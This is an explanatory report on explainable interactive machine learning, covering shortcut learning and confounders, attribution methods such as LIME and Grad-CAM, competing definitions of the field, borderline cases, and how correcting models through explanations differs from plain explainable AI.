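# Explainable interactive machine learning: what it is, how it differs from explainable AI, and whether it works

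## Background: interactive learning, explanations and wrong reasons

Explainable interactive machine learning (XIML) is a family of techniques in which people see explanations of a machine learning model's decisions and change the model by responding to those explanations. It draws on two older fields. In interactive machine learning, people repeatedly give a model feedback and see how it changes. Explainable AI (XAI) produces explanations of a model's decisions that people can understand. Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022) write in *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* that researchers have traditionally explored the two fields separately.

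### What accuracy can hide

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of categories. For example, it might classify a photograph as "wolf" or "husky", or an email as "work" or "personal". Developers train it on examples instead of writing its rule by hand. People attach the correct category (the label) to each example, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the classifier in many small steps until its outputs closely match the labels. The classifier usually gives every category a score or probability and predicts the category with the highest one.

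Developers normally test a model by splitting the labelled data at random, training on one part, and measuring accuracy (the share of correct predictions) on the rest, called the test set. This detects a model that has only memorised its training examples, but misses one whose rule works only within the collected data, because a random split leaves the same quirks in both parts.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) demonstrated the problem in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* by training a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but dropped to random guessing when the layout changed. At least three rules fit the training data: classify by shape, by position, or by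 the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). Test pictures from the same source cannot show which rule the network learned, and nothing in the training data favours the intended one. Geirhos and colleagues call a rule that passes the usual test but fails elsewhere a shortcut.

The same thing happens with real data. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals had more cases than others. A bigger dataset doesn't reliably solve the problem, since large datasets have systematic biases too.

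### Wolves, huskies and snow

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a faulty classifier to see whether people would notice the fault. They trained it to separate wolves from huskies using only 20 photographs, picked so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" wherever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, whatever the animal's colour, pose or position.

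Snow is a confounder here, meaning a feature that is associated with the right answer in the training data but does not determine it. When the classifier labels a wolf "wolf" because of the snow, its prediction is right for the wrong reasons. The phrase inverts the title of *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017), which distinguishes two properties of a model. A model is accurate if most of its predictions are correct, but it is right for the right reasons only if the rules it has learned also generalise well and agree with what experts know about the problem.

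The snow rule misclassifies some photographs, such as one of a husky in the snow. But these mistakes lower measured accuracy only if the test set contains such photographs, and a test set from the same source as the training data may contain hardly any. Adding more labeled pictures of wolves in the snow doesn't help, because the label "wolf" on each of them fits the snow rule as well as it fits a rule about the animal.

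Ribeiro and colleagues rigged the wolf classifier, but they also report a case they did not rig. It involves a classifier that sorted posts about Christianity from posts about atheism in 20 Newsgroups, a standard collection of online discussion posts. The classifier scored 94% on held-back posts but 57.3% on web pages about the same two subjects, which they gathered separately and in equal numbers, so that guessing would score about 50%. A second classifier, trained after they had removed many of the features that do not generalise, scored lower on the held-back posts (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%), so choosing by accuracy on the held-back posts would have favoured the classifier that did worse on the web pages.

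### Learning by asking, and learning from corrections

Labeling data takes money and expert time. Active learning, a long-standing branch of interactive machine learning, aims to reduce the number of labels needed by letting the algorithm select which examples to have labeled. According to *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2010), the key idea is that an algorithm can reach higher accuracy with fewer labels if it can choose its own training data.

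The common version starts with a small set of labelled examples and a large pool of unlabelled ones. The algorithm trains a model on the labelled set, then searches the pool for the example whose label would be most informative, often one on which the model is least certain. A person labels this example, called the query, and the algorithm moves it to the labelled set and retrains the model. The cycle repeats until the budget for labels runs out or the model is good enough.

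This uses an annotator's time efficiently, but as Teso and Kersting (2019) point out in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, the annotator doesn't learn what the model currently predicts, why, or what effect the last answer had. Confounders add another problem. A classifier that relies on snow may well be confident but wrong about a husky in the snow. A procedure that selects uncertain examples would then tend to skip the one photograph in the pool that could expose the fault.

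Coactive learning reveals more. Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012), in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, proposed it for systems such as search engines, where the user sees a result and responds with a somewhat better one. Suppose a search engine returns the ranking A, B, C, D and the user clicks on B and D. The clicks suggest that the user would have preferred B, D, A, C. That ranking need not be the best possible; it only has to be an improvement. Formally, in round $t$ the system receives a context $x_t$ (the query) and presents an object $y_t$ (the ranking), and the user's behaviour yields an object $\bar{y}_t$ with

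$$U(x_t, \bar{y}_t) > U(x_t, y_t),$$

where $U$ is the usefulness of the result to the user, which the system never observes directly. The simplest algorithm describes every result by a list of features $\phi(x, y)$, ranks results by a weighted sum of those features, and after each round shifts the weights $w$ towards the features of the user's version:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \phi(x_t, \bar{y}_t) - \phi(x_t, y_t).$$

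Shivaswamy and Joachims proved that this is enough when usefulness really is a weighted sum of the features. If every correction closes at least some fixed fraction of the gap to the best possible result, the average shortfall after $T$ rounds shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$. They also checked whether clicks are a sound source of corrections, using records of 16 students searching the web for answers to set questions. The rankings inferred from clicks were better than the originals for about 60% of queries and worse for about 10%.

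So the user of a coactive system sees the prediction and can correct it, which the annotator in ordinary active learning cannot do. But the user still doesn't see the reasons for the prediction, and a person who checks only answers will approve every prediction that is right for the wrong reasons. For example, when the wolf classifier is shown a wolf in the snow and predicts "wolf", the user has nothing to correct.

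### Three ways to compute an attribution

Explainable AI offers several kinds of explanation. The most important here is the attribution, which scores how much each part of the input contributed to a decision. The parts are words in a text and pixels or patches in a photograph, where software usually displays the scores as a heat map over the picture.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in the same paper as the wolf classifier, treats the classifier as a sealed box and probes it from outside. To explain the prediction for one photograph, LIME divides the picture into patches of similar pixels and makes many copies with different patches greyed out. It runs the classifier on every copy and records the score. It then fits a simple model to those scores, a weighted sum over the presence or absence of each patch, by minimising

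$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2.$$

Here $f(z)$ is the classifier's score for an altered copy $z$, $g(z')$ is the simple model's estimate from the list $z'$ of patches still present, and $\pi_x(z)$ gives more weight to copies that resemble the original $x$. Limiting the number of patches in the sum keeps the result readable. The simple model's weights are the explanation. A large positive weight on the snow means that the snow moved the score towards "wolf".

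Ribeiro and colleagues tried this on 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. The students first saw ten of the wolf classifier's predictions without explanations, eight correct and two wrong. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned the snow as something it might be using. After they saw the same pictures with LIME's explanations, three trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow. The group was small, and some of the change could come from answering the same questions a second time, though it is hard to explain the whole increase from 12 to 25 that way.

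LIME works on any model because it needs only the classifier's outputs, but it is slow. In 2016, a single explanation for a large image network took about ten minutes. Input gradients are much faster to compute, but they require a differentiable model, such as a neural network. The gradient measures how much the score for a category changes when one input value changes slightly. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) computed it for every pixel with a single backward pass through the network, the same calculation that training uses, and took the size of each pixel's gradient as its importance.

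Ross and colleagues tested both methods on a planted confounder. They added a small grey square to one corner of every image in a well-known set of handwritten digits. The square's shade depended on the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. Their network scored 99.6% in training but only 55% on the test, compared with 96% on the test when there were no squares. LIME and input gradients both identified the square as important. But input gradients can be tiny everywhere when the model is very sure of its answer, and then they reveal little about which parts of the input mattered.

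Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) apply the gradient deeper inside the model in *Grad-CAM* (Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping). The method works on convolutional networks, which are image networks whose layers produce feature maps, grids that record where in the picture some pattern occurs. Early layers respond to edges and textures, and late ones to things closer to whole objects. Grad-CAM takes the maps from the last convolutional layer, weights each by the average gradient of the category's score with respect to that map, adds them up, and keeps only the positive values. The result is a coarse heat map of the regions that raised the score. For the networks in the paper's main description, the heat map has 14 by 14 cells.

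Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM on a classifier they had trained on image search results to tell doctors from nurses. The heat maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the search results, 78% of the images for doctors showed men and 93% of those for nurses showed women. After they added female doctors and male nurses to the training images, keeping the totals the same, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%. A heat map shows where in an image the evidence is but not what it is, so people had to infer from the highlighted faces that the classifier was using gender.

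### Local, global and faithful

All three methods give local explanations, which each explain a single decision. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour as a whole, for example as a short list of rules. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that local explanations do not amount to a global one, because a feature that matters a great deal for one input may hardly matter overall, and vice versa. As a partial remedy, they pick a few varied inputs whose explanations together cover the features that the model uses most.

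An explanation is faithful if it reports what the model in fact relied on. A heat map can look sensible without being faithful, and this is hard to check because nobody knows exactly what a large network relies on. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore tested LIME on simple models that use at most ten known features for any input. LIME recovered over 90% of those features, though such models hardly need explaining. For large image networks, Selvaraju and colleagues compared heat maps with a slower procedure that covers one patch of the picture at a time and measures how the score changes. Grad-CAM's rank correlation with that procedure was only 0.254, where 1 is perfect agreement, but the three earlier methods they tested scored even lower, between 0.168 and 0.220.

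The methods can also disagree. Ross and colleagues joined measurements of iris flowers to records of breast tumours, so that the flower measurements became a confounder for the diagnosis. The network's accuracy fell from 92% to 81% without the flower measurements, so it was clearly using them. Input gradients revealed this, but LIME picked out only one important feature, which came from the tumour records. Ross and colleagues suspect that the dataset is an unusually bad case for LIME, because LIME works best when it can remove a few meaningful chunks of the input, and this table held only continuous measurements. Still, a doctor who saw only LIME's explanation would have had no reason to correct the network, because the feature it picked out was a medical one.

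## What the field is, what it aims at, and what counts as part of it

An explanation that reveals a confounder is of little use unless the person who sees it can act on it, and XIML gives them a way to do so. A method belongs to the field if the model gives a person an explanation, the person responds to it, and the response changes how the model behaves.

An experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues on the 20 Newsgroups posts meets all of them. They recruited people through an online marketplace for small paid tasks and showed them LIME's explanations of ten predictions, which were words with scores. The participants chose words that should not have mattered. The researchers deleted those words from the training data and retrained the classifier, running the process for three rounds in all. *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021), a survey of work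 on software that processes human language, uses this experiment as its worked example.

The definition is deliberately broad in some ways. A system with unfaithful explanations still counts as XIML, even though it is a bad one. For example, if a heat map highlights snow that the classifier never used, the person will correct a fault that isn't there, which Teso and colleagues call deceptive and wasteful. The resulting change to the model also doesn't have to be an improvement. Experiments have to test whether people's responses to explanations make models better, so the definition shouldn't assume that they do.

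"Behaviour" includes the model's outputs on inputs that nobody has tried yet. After a correction, the wolf classifier might give the same answers as before on every photograph in its test set but a different answer on a new photograph of a husky in snow.

The definition has to require that a person's response to an explanation reach the model through a set procedure. Otherwise, nearly all engineering that involves looking at an explanation would qualify. For example, Selvaraju and colleagues saw that their classifier's heat maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, so they added pictures of female doctors to the training data, and the classifier improved. This work falls outside the definition because their system had no channel for a response, and they chose how to change the data using their own judgement.

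### Narrower and wider definitions

Explanatory interactive learning (XIL) is narrower. Teso and Kersting proposed it in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (2018) as a framework in which the learner predicts an example's label and explains the prediction, and the user corrects the prediction and the explanation where necessary. As in coactive learning, the correction only has to be slightly better than what the learner produced. Teso and Kersting kept this procedure in 2019 and added the abbreviation. On a strict reading, XIL covers only local explanations, since each explanation accompanies a query about one example.

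Later papers loosened the framework. *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, 2020) describes a scientist who joins the training loop and revises the original model by giving feedback on its explanations. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) divides XIL into four steps: select examples, explain the predictions, obtain feedback, and revise the model. Examples can be selected by a person, at random, or by a strategy, and the paper uses random selection for all six methods it compares. XIL grew out of active learning, where the learner's choice of which examples to ask about is central, but this version makes that choice optional.

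Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni define explanation-based human debugging as fixing or mitigating bugs in a trained model using feedback that people give in response to explanations. They use "bug" to mean contamination in the learning or prediction process, not a programming error. This contamination causes the model to make wrong predictions or learn associations that lead to errors, so confounders and wrong labels in the training data both count. The cycle of explanation, feedback and update can run once or many times.

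The survey also explicitly excludes debugging without explanations, work that reveals bugs but doesn't fix them, and work that improves the explanations but not the model. These exclusions also follow from the three conditions. The restriction to language software doesn't follow from them, and reflects the survey's subject more than any difference in principle. The search yielded 15 studies, 13 of which included text classification, perhaps because untrained participants can easily say which words matter to a topic.

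Teso and colleagues take the widest view. Their overview covers the use of explanations in interactive learning to build new models and to debug and edit existing ones, in any domain, whether the explanations come from the machine, from people, or from both. They describe ALICE, by Liang and colleagues (2020), as a method in which the annotator does the explaining. ALICE finds pairs of categories that the model distinguishes poorly, and an annotator describes the difference in ordinary language. ALICE then converts the description into rules and alters the model to fit them.

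These definitions differ on three substantial points. The first is whether the model has to explain anything, which XIL and explanation-based debugging both require and the overview does not. The second is what the person's response may consist of. Koh and Liang (2017), one of the 15 studies in Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's survey, explain a prediction by pointing to the training examples that influenced it most, and the person checks whether those examples have the right labels. The person is responding to an explanation but correcting a label, whereas the distinctive feature of XIL is that the user corrects the explanation itself. The third is whether there has to be a fault, since a learner that has barely started has no settled behaviour to debug.

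The three conditions follow the overview on purpose and subject matter, and XIL in requiring an explanation from the model. The explanation matters in practice because without it, the person doesn't know what the model relied on. The field's main arguments, that explanations help people correct models and decide how far to trust them, also wouldn't apply.

### Names and abbreviations

The literature has no settled name for the whole field. Guo and colleagues (2022), as summarised by Teso and colleagues, use XIML to mean "explanation-driven interactive machine learning" and apply the term to a single system for a noughts-and-crosses game. Friedrich and colleagues expand XIL as "explanatory interactive machine learning", which would more naturally shorten to XIML, and call it a subfield of the methods that bring explanations into learning. This report similarly treats XIL as one framework within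 the wider field, which it calls XIML.

XIML can also stand for "explainable and interpretable machine learning", as it does in *The Grammar of Interactive Explanatory Model Analysis* (Baniecki, Parzych and Biecek, 2020). The two meanings are easy to confuse because that paper is also about interaction. The user moves through a series of charts about a finished model, using each to answer a question raised by the last, but nothing the user does changes the model.

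Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni use "explanation-based human debugging" as an umbrella term for both "explanatory debugging" (Kulesza and colleagues, 2010) and "human-in-the-loop debugging" (Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues, 2020). Readers searching for this literature need all three terms.

### Why combine explanation and correction

One motive for the field is trust. Teso and Kersting draw on Hoffman and colleagues (2013), who argue that trust between people depends on how competent and benevolent the other person seems, how understandable they are, and how quickly one can assert control when something goes wrong (directability). Benevolence often makes little sense for a machine, but the other factors still apply. A user can judge a classifier's competence by watching it over time, explanations make it more understandable, and corrections make it directable. On this account, trust requires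 both explanations and the ability to correct the model. In 2018 Teso and Kersting described their framework as a way of encouraging trust or, where appropriate, discouraging it.

The other motive is better feedback. A label gives an example's category but not the reason for it, which the training procedure must infer. A correction such as "ignore the background" excludes many wrong rules at once. Teso and colleagues claim that a few explanations from people are often worth many labels, and that people offer them readily. For the second claim they cite Stumpf and colleagues (2007), whose participants easily produced plenty of feedback when they could write whatever they liked, though plentiful feedback isn't always good.

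### Learning, debugging and editing

Teso and colleagues divide the methods by purpose, which also affects who leads the interaction and how much the method relies on the person being right.

When the aim is to learn a model from scratch, the machine usually leads by asking questions, and each answer changes the model a little. In a system by Lage and Doshi-Velez (2020), for example, the machine builds medical concepts with an expert's help, asking questions such as whether the variable "lorazepam" (a sedative) contributes to the concept "depression". The designers of such systems allow for imperfect answers.

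In editing, a domain expert inspects a model that is already at least partly trained, either directly or through its explanations, and changes what needs changing. A model may need editing even if it learned nothing wrong. *User Driven Model Adjustment via Boolean Rule Explanations*, by Daly, Mattetti and colleagues, points out that training data may lag behind current policy or lack some business logic. For example, a lender that has just changed its criteria has no data yet on loans granted under the new ones. Editing methods usually assume that the expert is right and use the feedback to constrain the model. This is reasonable for a policy change, where the expert may set the policy, but it also means that a mistaken edit can directly affect the model's decisions.

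Debugging starts from a model that misbehaves, often one too complicated to inspect directly. The explanation reveals the fault and gives the person something to correct. Teso and colleagues don't say whether the user or the algorithm leads debugging, and in practice it varies. The algorithm chooses the examples in caipi, Teso and Kersting's implementation of XIL, while the user chooses them in EluciDebug, an email sorter by Kulesza and colleagues (2015).

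Most of the work is on debugging, which accounts for 15 of the 22 entries in Teso and colleagues' table of methods. Five entries come under editing and only two under learning from scratch. Teso and colleagues acknowledge that these aims overlap, but separate them because the algorithms and the interaction tend to differ. Caipi, for example, is listed under debugging, but it could also count as learning from scratch because it follows the active learning cycle.

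### Explanation, feedback and update

Teso and colleagues sort the methods by aim, by the type of explanation the machine gives, by the type of feedback the person gives, and by how the model incorporates that feedback.

Teso and colleagues distinguish four types of explanation. Input attributions, which LIME and Grad-CAM produce, score the contribution of raw inputs. Example attributions identify the training examples that contributed most to a decision. Rules state conditions under which the model gives a certain answer, and Teso and colleagues treat them as global explanations. Concept attributions score the contribution of ideas that people recognise, such as "professional". The table below applies these types to a loan application, a case that Teso and colleagues also use, and adds a response that a loan officer might give.

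| Type of explanation | What the loan officer sees | A possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Input attribution | Salary counted most, then age | Age should not count |
| Example attribution | The application resembles one that the lender approved earlier | The earlier approval was a mistake |
| Rule | Approve if salary is above 50,000 and age is above 24 | Remove the condition on age |
| Concept attribution | The applicant counts as a professional | This occupation is not a profession |

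As the table suggests, the form of the explanation largely determines the form of the feedback. People can mark regions of a heat map or delete a clause from a rule. Some systems also let people write out their reasoning. In a hate speech example from Yao and colleagues (2021), which Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni quote, the feedback is that because one word is "dumb", another is a hateful word, and the first comes directly before the second, both words and their combination should count for more. Such feedback carries more information but takes more skill to give.

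The form of the feedback limits how the model can be updated. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni list three ways to do this. The system can adjust the model's parameters directly, which is fast because it needs no retraining, but a person can do this only when the explanation shows the parameters in a form they understand. It can change the training data and retrain, which works for any model. Or it can change the training process, for instance by adding an explanation penalty, a term in the training objective that grows when the model relies on parts that a person marked as irrelevant. The 2023 overview also includes post-processing, which adjusts the trained model's outputs without changing the model. According to Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, nobody had tested as of 2021 which of the three suits which task or type of model.

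### Where the ideas came from

Machine learning researchers used explanations to teach programs long before the recent work on neural networks. Teso and colleagues trace the idea to explanation-based learning in the 1980s (DeJong and Mooney, 1986; Mitchell and colleagues, 1986), in which a program generalises from a symbolic explanation to a logical concept. Teso and Kersting see two drawbacks in this logic-based tradition: it applies only to logic-based models, and its explanations can be proofs, which are hard for non-experts to follow.

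Later work collected explanations from annotators. Zaidan and colleagues (2007) had people supply rationales, the snippets of a text that support its label. A rationale has much the same content as an input attribution but comes from the annotator. Related work on feature supervision asked annotators which features matter for a category. Teso and Kersting report that annotators find rationales easy to give, and that indicating features can be easier than choosing the label.

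Researchers on user interfaces had meanwhile begun to show people what a classifier was doing and let them respond. Stumpf and colleagues (2009) let people comment on explanations of how a program sorted emails into categories. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni report that the comments drew mainly on common sense and knowledge of English, which a label alone cannot convey. Stumpf and colleagues used the comments either as constraints on training or to build a second classifier that worked alongside the main one. Kulesza and colleagues (2010) then introduced explanatory debugging, which Teso and colleagues regard as the first framework to use explanations explicitly in interactive machine learning.

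Teso and Kersting called their framework novel in 2018, and Schramowski and colleagues called XIL novel again in 2020, although all three conditions were in place a decade earlier. But the earlier interface work used simple models, mainly naive Bayes, a classifier that treats each word as separate evidence, so its parameters can be shown as an explanation. Teso and Kersting made the approach general, since caipi works with any classifier and any method that produces local explanations. Their 2019 paper makes the more modest claim that caipi is the first active learning method to use explanation corrections in such a general way, which is easier to defend.

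### Cases at the boundary

In learning from rationales, annotators give reasons for their labels, for example by highlighting the phrases that led them to label a film review "positive", and the training procedure uses those highlights. This falls outside XIML because the model never explains anything. Teso and Kersting note that most methods of this kind "produce no explanations at all". The annotator can say what ought to matter but has no way of knowing what the model got wrong. Someone asked why a photograph shows a wolf would probably mention the muzzle and the ears but wouldn't think to add that the snow is irrelevant.

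The same highlights can count as XIML if a user makes them in response to the system's explanation. *Query-by-Browsing has user explanations* (Dix, 2025) describes a version of Dix's system that takes explanations from users, both global ones that guide the learning as a whole and local ones. Dix had written earlier about the system's explanations of its own outputs. If a user reads one of those and replies with their own reason, the exchange is XIML, but a reason written without seeing one is a rationale, even if it is called an explanation.

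Explanation masks are harder to classify. A mask marks the parts of an input that should not matter, such as the corner of an image where the grey square sits. Ross and colleagues penalise a network whenever its input gradients are large inside the mask. If someone draws all the masks before training starts, the penalty acts on an explanation but no person responds to it, so masks collected in advance don't make a method XIML. The same penalty can be part of an XIML system if people draw the masks after looking at the model's explanations, even if they do so only once. Friedrich and colleagues include the penalty among the six XIL methods they compare.

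This distinction also affects how much annotation work is needed. Teso and colleagues point out that most datasets come without such masks, so someone has to draw them for the whole dataset. In an interactive setting, people need to mark only the mistakes the model makes.

A similar question arises when software replaces the person. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni count four such cases among their 15 studies, including Teso and Kersting's text experiments. In those experiments, the simulated user answered LIME's explanations using a list of relevant words chosen by an algorithm. The method is still XIML, because a person could take over from the software without any change to the method. But an experiment like this can test only whether correct responses improve the model, not whether people would give them.

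Koh and colleagues (2020) built models that first predict a set of concepts and then make a decision from those concepts alone. For example, a model might label the wings of a bird in a photograph as black and use that label to predict the species. If a user sees that the wings are brown and corrects the label, the predicted species can change. The user has responded to an explanation, but the model itself is unchanged and will mislabel the wings of the next similar bird in the same way. This kind of correction therefore falls outside XIML unless the system stores it and uses it later.

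A method can count as explainable interactive learning without retraining the underlying model. In the method of Daly and colleagues, a user who sees a rule behind a decision can change an age limit, delete a clause about gender or add one about employment. The system stores the edited rule as a layer on top of the trained model and, when a later case falls under that rule, works out whether the edit should alter the prediction. User feedback therefore changes decisions but not the underlying model's parameters, which is enough to count if "model" means everything that produces the decision. Teso and colleagues call the approach a "band-aid" and report that results get worse once the user's intentions diverge too far from what the underlying model learned.

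By this standard, it is uncertain whether the system that Guo and colleagues named XIML belongs to the field. Teso and colleagues list it under editing and say it takes feedback through post-processing, which would place it alongside the method of Daly and colleagues. But *Unpacking Human-AI interactions* (2024), a catalogue of ways people and AI systems exchange information, says that the user can accept or modify both the prediction and the rules, and that the model "does not update its prediction" in response. Two of the overview's four authors, Alkan and Daly, also worked on the system, which is some reason to prefer the overview's account. Both accounts may be correct if the system kept users' rules but left the model's own prediction unchanged. If the rules never affected any later decision, though, the system would fall outside the definition despite its name.

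Recommenders are easier to classify. Suppose a film service suggests a title "because you like horror", the user replies that a guest chose the horror films, and the service stops favouring horror. This meets all the conditions, even if the model that everyone shares hasn't changed, because the user's profile has changed and is part of what produces the recommendations. A thumbs-down on the film wouldn't count, because it responds to the recommendation and not to the reason. And if the stated reason had nothing to do with how the service chose the film, correcting it might change nothing. Teso and colleagues treat recommenders mainly as a neighbouring field with its own literature, but their table of methods includes work by Antognini and colleagues (2021), in which users criticise a recommendation through its explanation.

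Whether correcting a chatbot counts as XIML depends on how long the change lasts. A user might read the chatbot's reasoning, object to one of the steps, and get a different answer. If only that answer changes, the case falls outside XIML, like the bird with the wrong wings. The objection may also influence later answers in the same conversation, because the system normally feeds the earlier exchange back in as input. It seems best to treat this as a borderline case, since the change in behaviour is weak and disappears when the user starts a new conversation without that text. If the service stores the correction and applies it in future conversations, or its developers train the model on it, the case counts as XIML.

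## How it differs from plain explainable AI

Plain XAI and XIML can use the same explanation, but they differ in what happens after a person sees it. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME in both ways. They left their wolf classifier unchanged after showing students its explanations, but they retrained their newsgroup classifier based on people's responses.

The wolf experiment is an example of one-way explanation, in which communication ends when the person receives the explanation. Only the person changes afterwards, and may understand the model better, trust it less or make a different decision. The newsgroup experiment is an example of two-way explanation, in which the person can also change the model through the explanation.

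### Exploring, conversing and changing

The phrase "interactive explanation" can refer to either plain explainable AI or XIML. *X-SYS* (Labarta, Hoang and colleagues, 2026), a general design for software that delivers explanations, calls an explanation interactive when a user's actions can change "which model or explanation is shown, compared, or tested". Its examples are switching between types of explanation, trying out changes to an input, and comparing predictions. A user can change which model is shown without altering any model, so a system can meet this definition without being XIML.

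The name can refer to exploring an explanation, holding a conversation about it, or changing the model through it. In *Human-XAI Interaction*, Chromik and Butz describe an exploratory interface by Cheng and colleagues, in which users adjust an applicant's details and see how a university admissions classifier's prediction changes. It improved users' understanding, though it took more of their time. The users' adjustments change the prediction but not the model. A conversational system by Kim and colleagues answers typed questions about charts and explains how it found each answer. This helps users understand the system but doesn't change it either.

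Chromik and Butz reviewed 91 publications from a December 2020 search and sorted them by their concept of interaction. "Transmission" means giving the user one complete explanation. "Dialogue" covers exploring and conversing, and they state that it leaves the AI's behaviour unchanged. "Control" means adjusting the model or its data until the model behaves as the user wants. Their summary table assigns 68 publications to seven concepts, but only nine to "control".

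Not every system that gives users control over a model counts as XIML. Prospector, a tool by Krause and colleagues, shows data scientists what drove a prediction and helps them form ideas for improving the model, but they carry out those ideas in separate software. Selvaraju and colleagues worked the same way when they rebalanced their pictures of doctors and nurses. Yu and colleagues came closer to XIML with a criminal justice interface where users can both read about a classifier's trade-offs and adjust its thresholds.

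The word "scrutability" causes similar confusion. It usually means that users can question and correct a system. Chromik and Butz, however, list it as a goal of dialogue, which they describe as letting users question a system but not correct it.

### How many systems let people change them

Raees, Meijerink and colleagues (2024), in *From Explainable to Interactive AI*, looked for studies in which people interact with an AI system knowingly, on purpose and with some effect on it. They started with 268 studies from seven search terms, kept 39, and added 15 by following citations. They excluded all 58 studies found by searching for explainable AI, because those studies covered explanations of a system but no further interaction with it.

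Of the 54 studies that remained, 28 did not let users modify anything, 23 let them give feedback, and three let them actively modify the system. For example, a prototype by Nakao and colleagues lets people change how much weight a model gives each attribute to make the model fairer.

The figure of three isn't a count of XIML systems. Raees and colleagues reserve "active modification" for changes to the system's inner workings, and they describe Teso and Kersting's framework as having a feedback mechanism and perhaps some active modification. Much of XIML could therefore be among the 23. But they also report that users' feedback is mostly stored for developers to consult later, which wouldn't qualify as XIML. What happened to the 58 studies is also weaker evidence than it appears, because the review set out to exclude work that stops at explanation.

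A more informative figure may be that they classed 42 of the 54 interactive systems as opaque, in most cases because the study didn't report how transparent the system was. So most of the studies included either explanation or interaction, but not both.

### What correction demands of an explanation

An explanation can satisfy people without informing them. Chromik and Butz cite an experiment by Eiband and colleagues in which explanations with no real information still left people feeling that they understood the system. Explanations in XIML have to meet a higher standard, because an empty explanation can't help anyone correct a model.

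Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, wrote down such a standard and built EluciDebug, the email sorter, to meet it. Three of their principles concern the explanation:

- It should be sound, meaning that it doesn't present the model as simpler than it is.
- It should be complete, meaning that it leaves out nothing important that the model uses.
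- It should not overwhelm the user.

Four more concern the correction:

- The explanation should be actionable, so that the user makes the correction in the explanation itself.
- Every correction should be reversible.
- The system should always honour the user's feedback.
- It should show the effect of each correction, even a small one.

All of these are based on the expectation that users will come to understand the model over many small rounds of explanation and correction.

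The principles conflict. If a model uses 10,000 words, a list of all of them is complete but useless to most people. Listing only the ten most important makes the explanation readable but incomplete. Explaining a neural network as if it were a short decision tree also makes it readable, but the explanation then describes a different model. Kulesza and colleagues avoided this conflict by making the model small. Their system, EluciDebug, uses naive Bayes to sort messages into two folders, and it starts with only ten words because their tests had shown no gain from using up to 50. This works for hockey and baseball emails, but a large image network can't shrink in the same way, and LIME's short, simplified explanations of one are neither fully sound nor complete.

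The goals of being complete and being actionable also conflict. EluciDebug has one panel that explains the prediction for the selected message and another that lists every word the classifier uses. Users can add, remove and reweight words only in the full list. The message panel shows just the words in that message, so it couldn't replace the full list without hiding part of the model. Kulesza and colleagues suggest making both panels editable but leave open whether this would help.

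Honouring feedback turns out to be partly a mathematical problem. Naive Bayes estimates how likely the word $w$ is to appear in messages from folder $c$ as

$$\Pr(w \mid c) = \frac{p_{wc} + F_{wc}}{\sum_x p_{xc} + \sum_x F_{xc}},$$

where $F_{wc}$ is how often the word occurs in that folder's training messages, and the sums run over all the words. The term $p_{wc}$ is normally 1 and prevents a probability of zero for a word that hasn't yet appeared. When a user drags a word's bar upwards, EluciDebug raises $p_{wc}$, as if the word had occurred more often than it did.

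Without an adjustment, this correction would lose influence as the user labels more messages. Suppose a word has occurred twice and the user raises $p_{wc}$ to 6, which is then three quarters of the numerator. If further labelling brings the count to 80, the 6 is only 7% of the numerator. EluciDebug therefore keeps the ratio between the two terms constant, in this example by raising $p_{wc}$ to 240.

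The drawback is that a mistaken correction keeps its full influence however much evidence arrives against it, which makes the other principles more important. EluciDebug lets users undo as many changes as they like, but they can only undo a harmful correction if they notice the harm. The interface helps by marking every rise or fall in confidence with an arrow and every message that has changed folder with a grey background.

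Explaining and retraining both have to be fast. Kulesza and colleagues require the model to take in feedback in real time, which naive Bayes does easily, but they leave open whether their approach suits other models. Labarta and colleagues say any interactive explanation should appear within about one second, because a longer delay interrupts the user's thinking. In 2016, LIME was far too slow to meet that limit on large image networks, even without counting retraining time.

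### The argument that explanation is not enough

Meeting these demands is worth the trouble only if explanation alone falls short. It arguably does, because people often cannot repair the faults that an explanation reveals in a model. Knowing about a fault is of limited use without a way to fix it, so explanations should come with a means of correction.

The wolf experiment is good evidence that explanations can reveal faults, though they don't always, as LIME's failure with the flower measurements showed.

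A developer who finds a fault can collect new data and retrain the model. An ordinary user of an email program usually can't, and if the program learned its rules from that user's own messages, no developer may ever have seen those rules. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2010), in *Explanatory Debugging*, treat such learned rules as a program that its user has to debug. They complained that users could mark a mistake but couldn't explain to the program why it was wrong.

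An explanation can be useful even when the user can't correct the model. Someone who learns that a classifier relies on snow can ignore its output on snowy photographs, stop using it, or report the fault. But the classifier remains faulty, and people who haven't seen the explanation may still rely on it.

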